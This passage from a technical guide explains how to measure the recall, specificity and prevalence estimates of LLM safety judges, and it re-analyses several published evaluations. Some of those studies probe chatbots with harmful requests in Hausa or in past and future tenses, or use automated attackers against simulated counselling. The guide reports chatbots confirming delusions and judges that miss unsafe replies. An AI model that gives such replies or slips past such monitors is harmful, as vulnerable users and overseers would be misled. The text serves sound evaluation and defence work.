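| 50 | 79–96% | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 83–94% | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 200 | 85–93% | 10,000 | 200,000 |

The numbers of labels are averages. A random 20,000 outputs could easily contain 12 unsafe ones, or 29.

### How rare are unsafe outputs in practice?

Few companies publish such rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress among ChatGPT's users:

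| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Random messages needed to find 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 200,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 40,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 67,000 |

Signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common per weekly user as per message, so a rate means little without its unit.

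These figures count messages that call for a careful reply, and unsafe replies must be rarer. If 5% of the replies to messages about suicide were inadequate, they would make up 0.0025% of all replies, and finding 20 of them would mean labelling 800,000 randomly chosen replies.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates a lot, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Messages showing possible psychosis or mania are about that rare, so a judge with a specificity of 99.9% would raise about ten false alarms for every real case.

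In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had language models rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but it covers only sampling error. If the models wrongly flagged one in every 5,000 conversations, those errors would account for about 40% of the 0.048%.

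### The rule of three

If an evaluator finds no errors in *n* independent outputs, the upper 95% bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. When each output has a probability *p* of being an error, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

A judge that catches all 20 unsafe outputs in a sample could therefore still miss about 15% of unsafe outputs in general. Showing that recall is at least 95% takes about 60 unsafe outputs with no misses, and finding that many takes about 60,000 random labels at a prevalence of 0.1%. The same rule applies to false alarms. To show that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one in 5,000 safe conversations, an evaluator would have to check 15,000 of them and find no false alarms.

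The meaning of the bound depends on which conversations it is a percentage of. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 conversations with a mental health chatbot, clinicians read a random 600 without seeing the automated verdicts. A miss was a conversation about suicide or self-harm in which the chatbot offered no crisis resources. With no misses, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.5% of all conversations. If 1% of conversations were about suicide or self-harm, that bound would still allow the chatbot to fail in half of them.

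The rule of three also assumes that errors are independent. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automated quality gate for a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged none. By the rule of three, the gate's recall is at most 13%. But the misses had a common cause. The gate failed a conversation only when the chatbot crashed, didn't answer or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the quality scores of the language model acting as judge. In a set of 220 conversations, that model noted a suspected bug in 125, but its notes had no effect on the gate. Validating those notes would therefore not have shown whether the gate's verdicts were accurate.

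### Random, enriched and two-phase samples

Since random samples contain so few unsafe outputs, many evaluators look for them elsewhere. Their options differ in what they can estimate:

| Sample | How the evaluator draws it | Estimates well | Estimates badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every output has the same chance of selection | Specificity, prevalence if the sample is large | Recall, unless the sample is enormous |
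| Enriched | Adds unsafe outputs from attacks, user reports or test sets | Recall and specificity on outputs of that kind | Prevalence and precision |
| Two-phase | The judge labels everything, then people label random outputs from each group of verdicts | Precision, prevalence and, with enough passed outputs, recall | Recall, if people label few of the outputs the judge passed |

An enriched sample of 200 unsafe and 200 safe outputs gives a fairly narrow interval for the judge's recall with only 400 labels. The judge's precision and kappa on that sample don't apply in deployment, where unsafe outputs are rarer. Recalculating them for the deployment prevalence works only if the judge's error rates are the same there as in the sample.

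A judge's recall in an enriched sample often differs from its recall in use, because the added unsafe outputs differ from the ones that occur in use. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias, where a test looks better in a study that compares very ill patients with healthy volunteers. Recall shifts much as it does when the mix of harms changes. A judge that catches 98% of blatant unsafe outputs and 60% of subtle ones has a recall of 94% in a sample where 90% are blatant, but 71% in use if only 30% are. A larger enriched sample would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting the error.

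Artificial examples can have the same effect. The judge that Zhang and colleagues studied was better at catching errors visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than at catching errors that depended on earlier turns, such as losing track of the customer's basket. A test set of single replies written to be bad would have left out most of the hard cases.

Enrichment can also make results look worse. OpenAI picks difficult conversations for its tests of ChatGPT's replies, and says the error rates on them do not represent average traffic. Specificity will look too high if the safe outputs in the sample are all harmless small talk, and too low if they are all borderline cases.

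An evaluator who uses an enriched sample should take as many of the unsafe outputs as possible from real use and report recall separately for each source. If recall is 95% on outputs written for the test and 70% on outputs that users reported, their average doesn't estimate recall for any particular population of outputs.

### Verification bias

A two-phase sample draws outputs from actual use, but the evaluator has to account for how they were selected. Suppose a judge labels 100,000 outputs and flags 1,000. People read all 1,000 and find 200 unsafe. They also read a random 500 of the 99,000 that the judge passed and find one unsafe.

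| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Read by people | 1,000 | 500 |
| Found unsafe | 200 | 1 |
| Estimated unsafe in total | 200 | 198 |

People read every output the judge flagged but only one in 198 of those it passed. They found 201 unsafe outputs, 200 of which the judge had flagged. Each passed output they read stands for 198, so the single miss stands for about 198 misses. The weighted estimate of recall is therefore 200 / (200 + 198), or about 50%. Ignoring the difference in sampling rates would wrongly give 200 / 201, or 99.5%.

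Weighting changes specificity in the opposite direction. The judge had passed 499 of the 1,299 safe outputs that people read, so its unweighted specificity is 38%. Its weighted specificity is 99.2%. Precision is 20% with or without weights because it depends only on flagged outputs.

This mistake is called verification bias. It happens when the judge's verdict affects which outputs people check and the evaluator then treats the checked outputs as a random sample.

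Weighting removes the bias but can't make up for the lack of evidence about misses. If one output in a sample of 500 is unsafe, the exact 95% interval for the unsafe rate is 0.005% to 1.1%. Across 99,000 outputs, that means between 5 and about 1,100 misses, so recall could be anywhere from 15% to 98%. Even if none of the 500 were unsafe, the upper limit from the rule of three would be 594 misses, and recall could be as low as 25%.

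If the evaluator labelled 5,000 passed outputs and found ten unsafe, the recall estimate would still be 50%, but the interval would shrink to about 35% to 68%. To show that recall is at least 80%, the evaluator would have to rule out more than 50 misses among the 99,000 passed outputs, which takes a sample of about 6,000 with no unsafe outputs.

The same data are more informative about prevalence. The 200 confirmed cases show that at least 0.2% of outputs were unsafe, whatever the judge's recall. The best estimate is 398 in 100,000, or 0.4%, and the interval runs from 0.2% to 1.3%. The judge flagged 1% of outputs, 2.5 times the best estimate.

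Published studies handle the passed items in different ways. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) used a language model to find the mental health conversations in a larger collection. Three clinicians reviewed every conversation the model had marked as relevant or borderline, mixed with 150 it had rejected. Even if none of those 150 had been relevant, up to 2% of all the rejected conversations could still have been, by the rule of three. So a second model searched the remaining rejected conversations, and the clinicians reviewed what it found. This is a good way to recover missed cases, but it can't find cases that both models miss.

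Sharma and colleagues used a small model to discard conversations that seemed irrelevant and a larger one to rate the rest. The small model kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating. But the larger model assigned those ratings, so conversations that both models missed don't count as losses. For the human check of the larger model, they included extra conversations that it had rated severe. That is sensible for measuring precision, but unweighted figures from such a sample would overstate recall.

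### Sampling by risk

Another classifier, user reports or the judge's own score can help the evaluator find misses by picking out suspicious outputs among those the judge passed. In the worked case, suppose 2,000 of the 99,000 passed outputs look suspicious, and these contain 180 of the 198 misses. If people read 250 suspicious outputs and 250 others, and weight each group by its size, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 90, compared with about 198 for 500 outputs drawn at random from all 99,000.

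The improvement is partly illusory, though, because the other 97,000 outputs contain only 18 misses, and a sample of 250 from them will include none about 95% of the time. The evaluator will then estimate that there are no misses in that group, even though the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1,164. Risk scores reduce the number of labels needed to count misses among high-scoring outputs, but showing that there are few misses elsewhere still takes thousands of labels.

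Pinterest has run a system of this kind every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule:

1. Each item gets a weight, which is its number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance of selection above zero.
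2. The system draws items at random with probabilities proportional to these weights.
3. A language model labels the drawn items.
4. Each item's views are divided by its selection probability, so an item with half the chance of selection counts twice as much per view. The estimated prevalence is the violating items' share of the total.

The risk score affects only which items the system draws. If an item's score is too high, the item is more likely to be drawn but counts for less in the estimate. In three policy areas, the share of violating items in samples drawn this way was 6 to 11 times as high as in samples based on views alone.

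Sampling more violating items doesn't always improve the estimate. In a simulation with 10,000 draws, sampling by the risk score raised the share of violating items from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the interval about 46% narrower. Using the fourth power of the score raised the share to 20%, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few violating items with low scores then had very large weights, so the estimate depended on whether the sample included one. Dobi and colleagues recommend relying on the score only as much as needed to find enough violations.

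In tests with an out-of-date risk score, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true rate on average, but the intervals became up to 63% wider. This is a good way for a method to fail, because users can see that the estimate has become less certain.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a judge does the final labelling, as at Pinterest, its errors affect the estimated prevalence. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. It has the same form as the earlier correction for human raters' errors, and it follows from the earlier equation for a judge's measured rate. With *x* for the true prevalence and *m* for the measured rate, that equation becomes

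$$m = (1 - \text{specificity}) + (\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1)\,x$$

and therefore

$$x = \frac{m + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The numerator removes the expected false alarms. The denominator, which is Youden's J, allows for the unsafe outputs that the judge misses.

When unsafe outputs are rare, the result depends heavily on specificity. Here is the corrected prevalence for a judge that flags 2.5% of outputs and has a recall of 0.90:

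| Specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.975 | 0% |
| 0.980 | 0.57% |
| 0.985 | 1.13% |

A difference of one percentage point in specificity can move the corrected prevalence of unsafe outputs from zero to more than 1%. Recall matters much less. With a specificity of 0.98, raising recall from 0.80 to 1.00 lowers the corrected prevalence only from 0.64% to 0.51%. An evaluator needs about 3,000 labelled safe outputs to estimate a specificity of 0.98 to within half a percentage point.

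With fewer labels, the correction can give impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a judge's measurements of how often language models recommend titles from a given catalogue. For one set of films, it estimated specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. Its classifier, which decides whether two comments on a scientific paper make the same point, had a specificity of 91/94 in a human check. This implies a false-alarm rate of about 3.2%, so any measured rate below that becomes zero. But three errors among 94 labels are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. A zero obtained this way means that false alarms could explain all of the flags, though some flags may still be correct.

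The correction fails if the judge never flags anything. The gate in Zhang and colleagues' study had a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the formula gives 0/0. No statistical method can estimate the rate of defects from a gate's verdicts if they are the same for every conversation.

### Intervals for a corrected rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, object that people who use model judges often report the raw rate without an interval. They apply the Rogan-Gladen correction and calculate its variance from three sources of error:

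$$\text{Var}(x) \approx \frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n} + (1-x)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{n_{safe}} + x^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{n_{unsafe}}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of outputs that only the judge has labelled, *Se* is recall and *Sp* is specificity. The human-labelled sample, often called the calibration set, contains $n_{safe}$ safe and $n_{unsafe}$ unsafe outputs.

Suppose the judge flags 2.5% of 100,000 outputs, and the evaluator has estimated a recall of 0.90 from 100 unsafe outputs and a specificity of 0.98 from 1,000 safe ones. The corrected prevalence is 0.57%, with a standard error of 0.50 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 1.6%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for nearly 99% of the variance, so running the judge on another million outputs would barely help. Labelling 10,000 safe outputs instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval to about 0.2% to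 0.9%.

An evaluator estimating prevalence should therefore label mostly safe outputs, while estimating recall requires labelling unsafe ones. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels, which in this example gives about 17 safe outputs for each unsafe one. The rule uses the measured rate in place of the true prevalence, and here the measured rate is more than four times too high. With the corrected prevalence, the ratio is about 80 to one.

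The formula isn't reliable when the judge makes no errors on a sample. If the judge passes all 50 safe outputs, its estimated specificity is 1 and the formula includes no uncertainty about false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by adding one correct and one wrong verdict to each class before they calculate the interval.

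*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* gets its intervals by simulation instead. Each run draws new values for recall and specificity and a new set of papers, then recalculates the corrected rate. The simulation draws whole papers rather than single comments because comments on the same paper are related. Safety evaluators have the same problem when many outputs come from one conversation or one attack. They may learn little more about recall from a hundred unsafe replies to variations of a single prompt than from one.

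Dobi and colleagues normally report the language model's uncorrected rate, and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction only if the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. But this threshold is hard to check. At a measured rate of 0.1%, the evaluator has to know whether the false-alarm rate is above 0.01%, and ruling that out takes about 30,000 safe items with no false alarms.

### Prediction-powered inference

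Prediction-powered inference reaches a corrected rate without estimating recall or specificity. The evaluator measures how far the judge's rate differs from the human rate in a labelled sample, and subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on all outputs:

$$\text{estimate} = J_{all} - (J_{lab} - H_{lab})$$

$J_{all}$ is the share of outputs without human labels that the judge flags as unsafe. $J_{lab}$ and $H_{lab}$ are the shares of the labelled sample that the judge and the humans flag. If the judge flags 2.9% of the outputs without human labels and 3.0% of the labelled sample, and humans flag 1.1% of the labelled sample, the estimated unsafe rate is 2.9 − (3.0 − 1.1) = 1.0%.

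A refinement called PPI++ lets the evaluator decide how much to rely on the judge:

$$\text{estimate} = H_{lab} + \lambda\,(J_{all} - J_{lab})$$

Setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's labels, and λ = 1 gives the plain version. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the smallest variance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives this λ for safe/unsafe labels. If the judge has labelled far more outputs than people have, the best λ is the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe minus the share of passed outputs that are unsafe. When unsafe outputs are rare, the second share is tiny, so λ is close to the judge's precision and PPI++ gives less weight to a judge whose flags are mostly false alarms.

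Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ has a smaller variance still. They also tested the methods using human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen, the latter too wide to be useful. However, the judges were poor, and the simulations go no lower than a prevalence of 10%.

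Their formulas can also be used when unsafe outputs are rarer. The table gives the standard error of the estimated prevalence, in percentage points, when 1% of outputs are unsafe, the judge has a recall of 0.90 and people label 2,000 outputs. The judge has labelled so many more outputs that its flag rate is known almost exactly. The last row is for the two-phase design from the worked case, in which people label 600 flagged outputs and 1,400 passed ones.

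| Method | Specificity 98% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels of a random sample, no judge | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Rogan-Gladen, random sample | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference, random sample | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| PPI++, random sample | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Two-phase sample, weighted | 0.10 | 0.08 |

If the judge's specificity is 98%, the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge than to use Rogan-Gladen or the plain version. Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own method. They tested seven judges on the chatbot votes, and none was good enough for the corrected rate to beat using the same number of human labels directly. By their formula, a judge with 98% recall and 98% specificity is worth using only if more than about 2.2% of outputs are unsafe.

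PPI++ helps here, but only about as much as 38% more labels would. Using the judge's verdict to choose which outputs people label helps far more. With the less specific judge, this gives roughly half the standard error of PPI++ on a random sample.

Lee and colleagues point out that Rogan-Gladen still works on an enriched sample, where unsafe outputs are more common than in use, provided that recall and specificity stay the same. Plain prediction-powered inference does not. For example, at a true prevalence of 1%, the judge with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 2.88% of outputs in use. In a sample that is half unsafe, it flags 46%, which is four percentage points too few, so the plain method adds four points to the 2.88% and estimates a prevalence of 6.9%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 1%. Weighting the labelled outputs back to their shares in use would also work, but this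 requires knowing how likely each one was to be selected, which nobody knows for outputs collected from attacks or test sets.

Small random samples are a problem for PPI++ too. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 250 random outputs contain no unsafe ones 78% of the time. The best λ calculated from such a sample is 0, and the estimate and its standard error are both 0%. The rule of three gives a more realistic upper bound of 1.2%. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports a related failure in simulated audits of toxicity labels for online comments. The audits measured trends, such as whether longer threads are more toxic, and small random samples often left out the few comments that affected a trend most. In the worst case, 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true value in only 55% of audits.

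### When the judge's errors differ between groups

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge's recall and specificity are the same in the labelled sample as in the outputs being measured. Reusing one model's estimates for another can therefore distort a comparison between them. Suppose two models each produce 1% unsafe outputs, and the judge has a recall of 0.90 for both but a specificity of 0.98 for the first and 0.97 for the second. It flags 2.88% of the first model's outputs and 3.87% of the second's. If the evaluator uses the first model's recall and specificity for both, the corrected rates are 1.0% for the first model and 2.1% for the second, about twice its true rate.

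*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which using the same judge error rates for two models led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The models answered biology questions from an exam-style benchmark, and language models judged whether the answers were correct. One judge's recall plus specificity minus one was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for the other's. The Rogan-Gladen estimator divides by this number, so at 0.09 it multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven.

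Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model and sharing them across models only if they are similar. Checking this requires much of the labelling that sharing was supposed to save. Fiedler also cites Greiner's 2003 result that a corrected rate can be further from the truth on average than the raw one. Reporting both rates makes sense when the judge is poor or the labelled sample is small.

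Errors can also vary within one model's outputs or one website's comments. Yue and Vance compared labels from Claude Haiku with human labels on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that people considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that contained such words four or more times. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so Haiku's false alarms increased with depth:

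| Source of the labels | Change in toxic comments per level of depth |
|---|---|
| Human raters | −0.12 percentage points |
| Claude Haiku, raw | +0.93 |
| Claude Haiku, after the standard correction | +2.02 |

The correction made the false trend more than twice as steep. It subtracts the same false-alarm rate at every depth, which leaves the slope unchanged, then divides by recall plus specificity minus one, which steepens it.

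Yue and Vance's alternative is similar to Pinterest's. Haiku's scores help decide which comments people label, each comment has a known chance of selection, and the human labels correct the estimate. The automated labels affect only the width of the interval, so estimates of trends like this one are unbiased however bad those labels are. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out the rising trend that Haiku had produced.

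## Reading and writing a report of agreement

Papers on safety judges often report a few summary percentages and leave out the four counts behind them. A reader can usually work out the counts, but needs the sample size and three independent figures because the two-by-two table has four unknowns. Precision, recall and F1 provide only two independent figures, since F1 is calculated from precision and recall.

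### Recovering the two-by-two table

Write *E* for the number of outputs on which the judge and the reference differ, which is *n* times one minus the observed agreement. The number of correct flags, *a*, then depends on what the paper reports:

| Published figures, besides *n* | Correct flags (*a*) |
|---|---|
| Agreement, precision and recall | *E* / (1/precision + 1/recall − 2) |
| Agreement, number flagged and number unsafe | (flagged + unsafe − *E*) / 2 |
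| Recall, specificity and number unsafe | recall × unsafe |

The other three cells follow by subtraction. If a paper gives agreement, kappa and the prevalence π, a reader can get to the second row in two more steps. Expected agreement is $A_e = (A_o - \kappa)/(1 - \kappa)$, and the judge's flag rate is $(A_e - 1 + \pi)/(2\pi - 1)$. This method fails when about half of the sample is unsafe, because $2\pi - 1$ is then close to 0.

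Counts calculated from rounded percentages won't be whole numbers, so the last step is to try the nearest whole numbers and keep the tables that reproduce every published figure. With a few hundred outputs, often only one table does. If none does, one of the figures probably has a different denominator from the one its name suggests, or is an average over several raters.

### A "false negative rate" of 9.6%

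Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested whether three chatbots would answer harmful requests when the language or the tense changed. They put 60 requests to each model in English and Hausa, in four time frames, and a Gemini model judged all 1,440 responses. Two experts then labelled 270 of them:

| Published figure | Value | The authors' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
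| Agreement | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | correct matches |
| Kappa | 0.692 | substantial agreement |
| Precision | 94.4% | "unsafe" labels deserve trust |
| False positive rate | 3.7% | the judge is rarely too strict |
| False negative rate | 9.6% | the judge misses one violation in ten |

The table behind these figures takes four steps to recover:

1. The judge and the experts differ on 270 − 234 = 36 responses. Said and Sani mention 26 harmful responses that the judge overlooked, which leaves ten false alarms.
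2. Those 26 misses are 9.6% of 270, and the ten false alarms are 3.7% of 270. Both "rates" are therefore shares of the whole sample.
3. With ten false alarms, a precision of 94.4% allows 167, 168, 169 or 170 correct flags.
4. The corresponding kappas are 0.692, 0.690, 0.688 and 0.686, so only 167 fits.

| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: unsafe** | 167 | 10 |
| **Judge: safe** | 26 | 67 |

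The experts called 193 responses unsafe, and the judge missed 26 of them, so its miss rate is 13.5% rather than 10%. The difference is larger for false alarms. The judge flagged ten of the 77 safe responses, so its false-alarm rate is 13.0%, three and a half times the published figure.

Said and Sani present the kappa of 0.692 as agreement between the two experts. But the other figures alone put the kappa between the judge and the experts somewhere from 0.686 to 0.692. Either the two kappas happen to match or, more likely, 0.692 is the judge's. In that case it says nothing about how well the experts agreed with each other. (If the match is a coincidence, step 4 no longer picks out one table, but recall is still between 86.5% and 86.7%.)

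The corrected error rates also affect the main results. The judge labeled 64.8% of all responses unsafe, and Said and Sani describe their rates as conservative lower bounds because the judge misses subtle harm. This holds for the overall rate, which the Rogan-Gladen correction raises to about 70%. But the correction lowers any rate below about 49%, because false alarms then outnumber misses. The rate falls from 42.8% to about 41% for requests about the future, and from 23% to about 14% for Claude's answers to such requests in Hausa, the safest combination in the study. These corrections assume that the judge's error rates were the same in every condition.

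The 94.4% precision depends on the share of responses that were unsafe, which was 71.5% in this sample. If 1% of outputs were unsafe, a judge with the same recall and specificity would have a precision of about 6% and a kappa of 0.10. The judge disagreed with the experts on 13% of responses, but its own confidence averaged 0.99, so nobody could have used that average to detect its errors.

Said and Sani disclose that their Gemini judge may favour Gemini models. They had GPT-4o judge 150 of the responses again, and it labelled 18% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, compared with 26% for the Gemini judge. If each of the three tested models supplied 50 of the 150, that is nine responses against 13. A net difference of four responses is a reason to look further, but it is weak evidence that the judge favours its own family. Both judges labelled 40% of Claude's responses safe, which Said and Sani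 describe as an identical consensus. But equal totals don't show that the judges picked the same responses, as judge H's cancelling errors illustrate.

*IndicSafe* also reports errors as a share of all outputs. Its error analysis found 33 false negatives (8.25%) and 15 false positives (3.8%) among 400 outputs. If the judge flagged 18.7% of these outputs, the same share as in the full benchmark, it would have flagged about 75, 60 of them correctly. It would therefore have missed 33 of about 93 unsafe outputs, or 35%.

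### Kappas that pool several questions

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the study of replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, reports a kappa of 0.75 between its best judge and the human consensus. The researchers preferred kappa to F1 because they expected far more "no" than "yes" answers, but kappa and F1 are nearly equal when "yes" is rare.

The 0.75 covers seven questions at once, such as whether a reply validates the user's delusion or fails to suggest professional help. The judges answered each question for the same 64 replies. On individual questions, kappa ranged from 0.34 for the weakest judge to 1.00 for the best.

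A judge with almost no skill can get a high kappa when questions are pooled. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 90% of replies on one question and for 10% on another. A judge that always answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second is right 90% of the time. Across both questions, half of its answers and half of the correct ones are "yes", so expected agreement is 50% and the pooled kappa is 0.80. But its kappa on each question is 0, because it gives every reply the same answer. The study's judges did better than this, but we know that from their kappas on each question and couldn't know it from the pooled kappa alone.

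A majority vote of the three judges had its lowest kappa, 0.34, on whether a reply embellishes the delusion. Failures of this kind matter. For example, when a user claimed to have magical powers, one of the tested chatbots advised creating a protective barrier against "negative energies". Suppose that 20 of the 64 replies embellished a delusion. A judge would have a kappa of about 0.34 if it found six of them and raised one false alarm, or if it found all 20 and raised 24 false alarms. The first judge would be dangerous as a safety check because it would miss 14 of the 20 replies, while the second would mostly be a nuisance.

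The researchers also acknowledge that their raters had no clinical training and that the 64 replies answer only 16 different messages, all from simulated users with psychosis. The two raters had a kappa of 0.80 before they settled their differences. The researchers published their data, so anyone can count the misses for each question.

*Chain of Risk* pools even more verdicts. It studies models that show their reasoning before they answer, and scores both parts from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles. Its kappas of 0.71 for reasoning and 0.74 for answers come from 80 texts with 20 verdicts each, one per principle. The earlier conversion of 0.71 into recall plus specificity doesn't apply because it assumed one verdict per text, with half the verdicts unsafe.

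The paper's results use a different verdict from the one it validated. A text counts as unsafe if its score on any of the 20 principles reaches 4, so false alarms add up across principles. If a judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe texts on each principle, and these errors were independent, it would flag about 10% of safe texts on at least one.

Failures are also far rarer in the cases the paper counts than in its validation sample, which deliberately balanced the different kinds of failure. "Leaks", in which the model reasons unsafely but gives a safe answer, made up between 0.02% and 3.05% of each model's 41,000 cases, with a median of 0.24%. The lowest rate, about eight cases, shows that the judges don't raise false alarms in large numbers, but not whether those eight were real leaks.

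The judges can also create a false leak by overlooking an unsafe answer that follows unsafe reasoning. In a separate test with 2,000 prompts, the judges called 29% of the answers from one small DeepSeek model unsafe. At a similar rate, overlooking one unsafe answer in 20 would produce false leaks in about 1.5% of cases, close to the 1.57% reported for this model. The validation would have to measure recall on whole texts to rule this out.

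*Chain of Risk* usefully reports how well the humans agreed with one another. Their kappas were 0.62 for reasoning and 0.68 for answers, slightly below the kappas between judges and humans.

### Recall above 91% with a kappa below 0.4

Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, used a language model to judge whether chatbots acting as counsellors harmed simulated clients. Their main text describes agreement with human annotators as strong. An appendix gives kappas of 0.33 to 0.39, which it calls "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale, and recalls of 91.5% to 95.2%. It also gives agreement and precision, so the counts can be recovered:

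| Reference | Harmful: flagged | Harmful: missed | Safe: flagged | Safe: passed | Recall | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 75 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 91.5% | 44% | 0.33 |
| Annotator B | 63 | 4 | 14 | 9 | 94.0% | 39% | 0.39 |
| Harmful only if both say so | 59 | 3 | 16 | 8 | 95.2% | 33% | 0.34 |

The rare class in this sample is "safe". The judge flagged more than half of the safe dialogues, whichever reference is used. It flagged 86% to 88% of all dialogues, so flagging at random at that rate would have given a recall of 86% to 88%. A judge that flagged everything would have agreed with annotator A on 90% of dialogues, compared with 87% for the actual judge.

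The low kappa partly reflects disagreement between the annotators. Both gave a verdict on 86 dialogues, and both called 62 of these harmful. Annotator A called only nine dialogues safe and annotator B called 23 safe, so they agreed on "safe" for at most eight of the remaining 24. Their agreement was therefore between 72% and 81%, and their kappa was at most 0.41. The judge may be about as consistent with each annotator as they are with each other.

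False alarms can inflate the success rate in this test because it stops as soon as the judge reports harm. An automated client tries to provoke a harmful reply, revising its approach up to five times. Lee and colleagues report success rates of 91% to nearly 100%. If the judge wrongly flagged 56% of safe conversations, as it did with those annotator A marked safe, and its errors were independent, it would report a success within five attempts 98% of the time even if no reply was harmful.

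That is too pessimistic as a general description of the judge. When Lee and colleagues tested a rival attack method, TAP, on GPT-3.5, the same judge flagged only 1.4% of cases as harmful, so it must pass most replies that are clearly safe. The safe dialogues in the validation sample were probably borderline. But a search that revises its attack until the judge flags a reply as harmful is likely to produce many borderline replies, so the published success rates may still be too high.

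A check with a second language model also gives reason for doubt, because the two judges gave the same verdict on only 41% to 62% of the replies, depending on which chatbot wrote them. Lee and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to differences between the chatbots. That might explain why agreement varies between chatbots, but not why the two judges disagree on about half of the same replies.

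### What to report

None of these problems would have taken much space to prevent. A validation of a safety judge should contain the following:

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| The four cell counts | Readers can calculate any statistic from them, and a mislabelled rate does no lasting harm. |
| How the evaluator drew the sample | Recall from deliberate attacks may not apply to ordinary use, and a sample chosen by the judge's verdicts needs weights. |
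| Prevalence in the sample and in use | Precision and kappa change with prevalence, so readers need both figures to adjust them. |
| Recall and specificity, with intervals | They separate misses from false alarms, and the intervals show how few unsafe outputs may lie behind a percentage. |
| Results by harm category | A judge can find every insult and miss most of the dangerous instructions. |
| Agreement between humans | It shows how clear the definition of "unsafe" is and how far to trust the reference. |
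| Any coefficient, with its exact version | Different versions give different values for the same labels. |

The counts must refer to the verdict that the results depend on. If an output is classed as unsafe when any of its 20 scores is high, the table should contain one verdict per output, not 20. If several people labelled the outputs, the report should include the method used to combine their labels into one reference label.

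*IndicSafe* illustrates the last item in the table. Its judge chose among four labels, and the authors calculated both ordinary kappa and versions that give partial credit for near misses. With the more generous weighting, kappa rose from 0.59 to 0.71 for misinformation but fell from 0.66 to 0.61 for hate speech. The weighting also required ranking the labels "unsafe", "ambiguous", "refusal" and "safe", although the authors acknowledge that they have no strict order. A reader who sees only "kappa = 0.71" can't tell that the value depends on the weighting and on an assumed order of labels.

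### A filled-in report for judge M

Below is an example of such a report for judge M. The counts are the same ones used throughout, but the sampling details, harm categories and individual human labels are invented. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Item | Judge M |
|---|---|
| Cell counts | 18 correct flags, 18 false alarms, 2 misses, 962 correct passes |
| Sample | 1,000 replies drawn at random from one month's use; the raters did not see the judge's verdicts |
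| Prevalence | 2.0% in the sample (1.3–3.1%); the same estimate applies to that month's use |
| Recall | 90% (70–97%) |
| Specificity | 98.2% (97.1–98.8%) |
| Unsafe replies found, by category | Harassment 10 of 10, dangerous medical advice 7 of 7, chemical weapons 1 of 3 |
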